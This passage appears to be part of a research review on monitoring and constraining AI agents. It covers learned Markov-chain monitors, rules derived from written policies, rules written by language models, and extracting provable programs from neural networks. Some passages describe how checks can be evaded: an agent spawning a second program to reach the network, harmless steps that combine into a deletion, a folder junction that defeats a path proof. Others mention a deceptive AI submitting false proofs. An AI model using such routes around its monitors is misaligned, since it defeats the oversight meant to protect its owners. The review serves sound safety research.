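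The method first represents each moment of a recorded run as a state, defined by the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state. In the paper's data, when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps, an estimated probability of 16.8 percent. The result is a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability for each transition.

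A smaller, made-up chain shows how to calculate the risk. Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on has an 80 percent chance of finishing safely and a 20 percent chance of leaving. Once it has left, it has a 50 percent chance of coming back in time and a 50 percent chance of staying away too long. Let a be the risk of an eventual violation while the robot is in the kitchen, and b the risk once it has left:

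a = 0.2 × b

b = 0.5 + 0.5 × a

The solution is a ≈ 0.11 and b ≈ 0.56, so the chance of staying safe is 89 percent in the kitchen and 44 percent outside it. If the monitor requires at least a 70 percent chance of safety, it intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen. If it requires 90 percent, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, so the robot can't cook.

ProbGuard found the same trade-off with a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The monitor either stopped the robot, or warned it and let it plan again.

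| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved most of the robot's usefulness but left one run in seven unsafe, because the language model could ignore them or fail to find a safer plan.

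In simulated driving with a 70 percent requirement, ProbGuard predicted every violation, sometimes 38.7 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 30 percent, it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before the violation.

ProbGuard learned each chain from only 30 runs. The ProbGuard paper calculates that a statistical guarantee for the household tasks would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. The guarantee would also require the next state to depend only on the current one. A robot that has just received an urgent request may be more likely to leave the kitchen, but the chain can't take this into account unless a predicate records the request.

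ProbGuard separates what the agent does from what it may do. The chain describes the agent's observed behaviour, while an expert defines the forbidden state. If the agent often leaves the stove unattended, the chain predicts more violations, and the behaviour remains forbidden.

### Rules from a written policy

Companies often already have a policy, such as an airline's rule against refunds once a passenger has flown. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many such requirements ordinary program code could enforce. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents. In 61 percent, the agent received no safety requirements, and in another 24 percent it received only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". These 85 percent stated nothing that a program could verify.

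The researchers then examined the requirements for agents in three benchmarks. Two, on airline bookings and an in-car voice assistant, came with checkable policies. The third, on medical records, had none, so the researchers used language models and an automated hazard analysis to create one. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 percent. All but five of these needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

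The other 33 requirements concerned tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, or matters of judgment. For instance, an airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program can't easily tell what counts as asking. The researchers suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but the rule would frustrate a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

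| Agent | Language model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks didn't reduce task success on any of the benchmarks. The gains for airline bookings could be due to chance, but those for the other two agents were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, because an agent that learns why its request failed can try something else. With the checks on, there were no violations by definition, since the same checks were used to count them. The result therefore doesn't show whether the checks captured what the policies meant.

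### When language models write the rules

A language model can also translate a policy into rules. In the AgentSpec experiments, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of their test cases as examples. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky programs among the rest. For household hazards, the paper reports a precision of 95.6 percent and a recall of 71.0 percent. (It also gives 95.6 percent as the share of risky cases stopped, which is what recall measures, so one of the labels must be wrong.)

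Some of o1's rules were too narrow. A rule to protect important configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring because of a warning about pouring liquids. GPT-5 made both kinds of mistake when it wrote rules in *AIR* (2026). The uncorrected rules detected 85 to 96 percent of incidents, depending on the type of agent.

Language models sometimes write rules that can't work. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a 26-billion-parameter model turn customer-service policies into rules. They found structural defects in 37 percent of the candidate rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop. The shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify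 customers. Simple checks on the rules and the list of tools caught such defects. A stronger model produced fewer defects, but one of its rules would have blocked every request.

After these checks and repairs, 2.6 percent of the airline agent's changes to bookings or other data broke the policy, down from 66.3 percent. But the checks examine one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other's tools.

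Language models do much better when they get feedback on every mistake. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code to screen its own moves in 145 text-based games. The model revised the code when a game reported an illegal move, and the final versions prevented all illegal moves. An agent working on a computer doesn't always get such feedback. For example, deleting the only copy of a thesis doesn't produce an error.

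### Policy and behaviour as sources

*AgentGuardian* (2026) records an agent during a trial period and learns which inputs each tool receives and in what order the agent uses the tools. These patterns then become the rules for what the agent may do. Like other constraints inferred from behaviour, they can permit harmful actions that the agent took during the trial and block useful ones that it never took.

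A written policy can forbid an action the agent has never taken, and it doesn't become more permissive when the agent misbehaves. But turning the policy into precise conditions is difficult, as *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) notes about rules for access to computer systems. Recorded behaviour helps with this because it shows what a rule would do in practice.

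One policy that Yu and colleagues used required a phone company's agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The language model's rule reversed this and blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule had no structural defect, but the researchers found the mistake when they ran it on old traces. It refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had completed its task. The old traces alone couldn't have established the policy, because if an agent had always requested payment too early, a correct rule would have looked faulty.

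AutoSpec also uses both sources. Its cases come from the traces, and its judgments about safety come from the experts' rules and the labels.

### What no predicate names

For an agent with a few specific tools, people can list most of the ways it could do harm. But none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents that Hong and colleagues reviewed included checkable rules that applied across tasks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives part of the reason such rules are hard to write. A developer can work out what an ordinary program needs to access, but a language model can act as many different programs, and the user who gives it a task may know nothing about security.

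Coding agents are especially hard to constrain with rules because they can achieve the same effect in many ways. In one of AutoSpec's examples, a rule checks for network calls, but a program gets past it by starting a second program that contacts the network. A predicate that looks for particular commands will keep missing such alternatives. Putting the check where the effect happens is safer. For example, a delete function can refuse to delete any file outside the temporary folder, which works as long as the agent has no other way to delete files.

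A harmful result can also come from steps that are harmless on their own. Suppose the file-clearing agent can also move files. On Monday it moves a thesis into the temporary folder to free up space elsewhere, and on Tuesday it empties the folder. Neither step breaks the rule against deleting files outside the temporary folder.

AutoSpec's rules normally apply to one step at a time. The paper's example of stolen passwords combines two predicates, "reads credentials" and "contacts an external host". Ma and colleagues write that the two hold at different steps, but by their own definition the rule applies only if both hold at the same step. The rule would therefore miss the theft unless one of the predicates also covered earlier steps. In *Trident* (2026), each policy is a state machine that tracks earlier tool calls and can save details from them. Such a policy could record where the thesis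 came from, but only if its author had thought this might matter.

New models change which rules an agent needs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures by coding agents in a single project and later replayed five with and without the rules or checks written to prevent them. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, finished four of the five tasks. In three of those, the old failure didn't happen even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent left some figures in the documentation out of date unless an automatic check was in place. The tests were small, with three runs for each version, but they suggest that some rules become unnecessary while others remain essential. As with expert systems, someone has to keep testing which rules are still needed.

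*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports that a rule that suits one model can be too strict for another. The more serious risk is that a new model finds a harmful method that older models never used. The old traces would contain no example of it, so rerunning them would not reveal the gap in the rules. AutoSpec can add a rule only after someone has labelled a trace of the new behaviour as unsafe, and if no existing predicate describes that behaviour, someone has to write a predicate first.

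## Can a program be read out of a model's internals?

Researchers have turned some small neural networks into short programs and proved one of those programs correct for every possible input. They aim to replace a network with code instead of guarding it with external rules. For language models, researchers can so far describe only parts of the computation, and the descriptions leave out much of what those parts do.

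### Extract the program, prove it, discard the network

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated requirement. Their plan has four steps:

1. Train a network until it has discovered a good way to do the task.
2. Write a precise specification of what the code must do and must never do.
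3. Turn what the network learned into ordinary code.
4. Prove that the code meets the specification.

People would stay in charge of the second step, and AI would do most of the rest. Computers that control anything dangerous would run only code that has a valid proof. The code replaces the network, so the proof covers what runs.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a trained network can be discarded because networks are special only in how they learn. A small change to a network's weights changes its outputs gradually, and training can use this to find changes that help, whereas a search through ordinary programs has no such guide. Once training has found a good method, the network no longer has this advantage, and ordinary code should be able to carry out the method just as well.

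Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the code and the proof, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes 300 lines of Python. A deceptive AI gains nothing by submitting a false proof, as long as it doesn't also write the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controlling AI that is smarter than people. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. But the theorem applies to a formal description of the system, so the violation might be impossible in the real world. A proof might also exist but be too long for anyone to find. Their argument is a good reason to look for proofs, but it doesn't show that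 every unproved system will fail.

### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, carried out the whole plan on a tiny scale. Their method works on recurrent networks:

1. Train the smallest network that gets every test case right.
2. Simplify the weights without changing the outputs. Many sets of weights compute the same thing, and the method looks for a tidy one. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
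3. Make the internal state discrete. The method records the state on many inputs, groups the values into clusters and labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all a multiple of 1.5 plus 0.2, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Search for simple formulas that give the next state and the output, and insert them into a Python program.

One network had learned to add binary numbers from examples. Its internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output digit and a carried digit. If s and t are the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted program amounts to two rules:

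an odd number of s, t and the carry are 1 → the output digit is 1

at least two of s, t and the carry are 1 → the new carry is 1

This is the method children learn at school. The second rule is an m-of-n expression like those researchers extracted unit by unit in the 1990s. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program starts from the right. It adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 0 and the carried 1, and again writes 0 and carries 1. The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the result is 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, however long they are.

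The simplification in step 2 makes programs much easier to read. Without it, a program that adds up the last five numbers was full of constants such as 480 and 472, which hid what it was doing. The version produced with the simplification stored the last five numbers and added them.

The method succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. That rate overstates how well it works, because the researchers had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. Some attempts failed narrowly because noise in the network's state put a few wrong entries in the table that the formulas had to fit. Others failed because the network used a quantity that varied smoothly, which left no separate clusters to label. This happened on tasks that asked for the most common number so far. Extracting state machines by clustering has the same weakness.

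### Transformers built to become programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer before training so that the trained model can always be converted into Python. Each part of the transformer reads a few named variables and writes its result to a new one. An attention head either copies a value from one matching position or counts the matches, and the other layers work as lookup tables. The model can at first blend several options, such as which variable to read, but training gradually forces it to choose one.

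The resulting programs got more than 99 percent of output symbols right on five of seven tasks, such as sorting and reversing short sequences. But the restrictions reduced accuracy on the hardest versions of the tasks, with longer inputs and more symbols, where the programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind ordinary transformers. The programs could also be odd to read. One sorting program ran to about 300 lines, and part of it looked for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, which is a useful guess for short lists of small numbers but not a general way to sort.

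In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such models again and counted how often the complete answer was right. The table gives their best results before they changed the training data.

| Task | Symbols correct | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
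| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

The counting program had a perfect score, but a verifier based on the solver Z3 found that it answered six when the input was seven 4s. The cause was visible in the code. The program counted to seven correctly but could not output seven, because no training example had needed that answer. A similar model failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000. After retraining with added examples that had larger counts, all five models were right on every input. This is good evidence that extraction and verification can find and fix a fault that sampling missed, at least for lists of up to seven values.

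Other results were less encouraging. At one point in training, an addition model got 90.5 percent of complete answers right while it was still blending options, but the program the researchers extracted at that point got only 14.2 percent right. After further training to sharpen the choices, accuracy was 56.1 percent. Verification time also grew quickly with input length. On one task, Z3 took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours. The frequency-ranking programs were each more than 2,000 lines long. Lee and colleagues could trace why a program gave a particular wrong answer, but they couldn't work out its overall method.

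### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers they had trained in the usual way. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method first translates the whole network into a RASP program, and this translation is exact if one type of layer behaves almost linearly. The method then deletes or simplifies every part that makes little difference to the output.

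The first translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string had 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines. The pruned program counts how often each letter has occurred and outputs the one with the highest count.

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs. When the network could handle inputs longer than any in its training, they succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. They failed on all six problems where it couldn't. They suspect that those networks rely on tangled shortcuts instead of a general method, in which case there is no short program to find. This is a problem for auditors, because the method can't describe the networks most likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

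### How much of a language model can researchers describe?

A language model does many tasks, so researchers usually try to explain one small behaviour or one component. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they deleted as much of the model as they could without ruining its performance. The remaining parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

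One circuit uses only nine connections to decide whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. One unit detects the opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuits had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means they typically gave the right symbol a probability of about 86 percent. The loss is closer to a measure of accuracy than of fidelity to the full model.

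Better evidence came from a circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the text so far. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause errors, and long lists caused errors in ordinary models too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be understood individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading systems.

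A replacement model is an existing language model with some of its parts swapped for more readable ones. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to trace how commercial models reach particular answers. According to Gao and colleagues, these traces don't fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, and they are clean only for one prompt at a time. Unlike a program, a trace can't predict the model's answer to the next prompt.

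Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads with programs in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write Python functions that predict, from the text alone, which words each head attends to. In the language model Llama-3B, the best functions overlapped with the real attention patterns by 79 percent on average. Across three models, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16 percent at best. Replacing 30 to 40 percent of the heads did not clearly hurt performance on multiple-choice questions.

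At first, however, deleting the same heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs. In GPT-2, an early language model, the difference became visible only after about half of the heads were gone. Many heads attend mostly to the first word and contribute little, so a program can replace them without doing much. The programs also predict only which words a head attends to. The network still determines what the head does with those words, and all the other layers are unchanged.

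Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, wrote rules that predict when a "feature", a recurring pattern in an attention head's output, is active in the small version of GPT-2. One feature turns on at the word "then" if "If" came earlier. Another turns on at the end of a web address, unless the word "twitter" appears in the text. People easily miss such exceptions when they look only at examples that activate the feature.

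About 100 rules each were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test may have been too easy, since it compared the strongest examples of each feature with random text, so it contained few near misses. The number of rules is also a problem. The researchers allowed 2,048 features for each of the model's 144 heads, so at 100 rules per feature, attention alone would take about 29 million rules.

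### Knowledge that may have no short program

A language model has absorbed so many facts and habits of speech that no short program could reproduce them all. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple program. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that the program doesn't have to be short, because a computer checks the proof. They expect long programs to divide into functions, each with its own proof. People write programs that way, but training doesn't necessarily produce programs with that structure, and the 2,000-line ranking programs weren't clearly divided.

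Another reply is to extract only what matters for safety. Gao and colleagues suggest studying a narrow behaviour such as deception, and Huang and colleagues think language models may contain small programs for particular tasks. Narrowing the target would make extraction easier, but a proof about one part of a model doesn't guarantee anything about what the other parts do.

The most convincing reply is to leave the knowledge in the network and require a proof for each action. Tegmark and Omohundro also allow this, but it amounts to a shield, which doesn't need an extracted program.

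### Requirements that nobody can state precisely

A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and suggest starting with simpler requirements, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Some of their other examples are harder to formalise than they look. They want machines that make DNA to require a proof that each design is safe for people, which would need a formal definition of harm and a reliable model of what any new virus does in the body. A machine could instead check designs against a list of known dangers, which is easy to specify but would not cover new ones.

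The same difficulty arises with much smaller agents. The rule "never delete files outside the temporary folder" is easy to formalise, but "never delete anything the owner would miss" is closer to what the owner wants, and nobody can write it as a condition on files.

The proof must also make assumptions about the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe AI was feasible and pointed out that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. More ordinary mistakes are likely to come first, such as a heater that is stronger than the model assumes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose calculating how far a formal model can be from the physical system, and proving limits on the probability of harm where certainty is impossible, but they list both as problems for future research.

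### What cheap proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps of their plan were writing the code and proving it correct. Proving properties of seL4, the small core of an operating system, had taken engineers a huge effort. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, at least in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 percent came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

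If the same happens for software, engineers could prove properties of much longer programs, and repeat the proofs whenever retraining changes a network's program. They could also rely less on checking every input. The proof for binary addition covers numbers of any length, while the check of the counting models stopped at seven values. But a proof like that depends on the program following a general method. If the program is made of thousands of special cases, the proof may have to go through them one by one. If the program is wrong, as most of the extracted ranking and addition programs were, even the best prover can only find the error.

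Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help anyone choose the right property to prove. An AI could easily prove that a program deletes only files whose path begins with the temporary folder, but the program could still delete a thesis stored elsewhere if a junction in the temporary folder links to the folder that holds it. Easier proofs also don't make the model of the world more accurate or extract the program from the network.

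AI may make extraction unnecessary for some tasks by writing the code directly. In Michaud and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, solved 30 of the 62 tasks from examples alone, and language models have become far better programmers since. Tegmark and Omohundro had considered this route, but worried that an AI able to write all its knowledge as code might already be too powerful to control. That isn't a concern for simpler jobs. An owner could ask for a new file-clearing program and a proof that it stays inside the temporary folder, though this wouldn't help an auditor understand the old agent.
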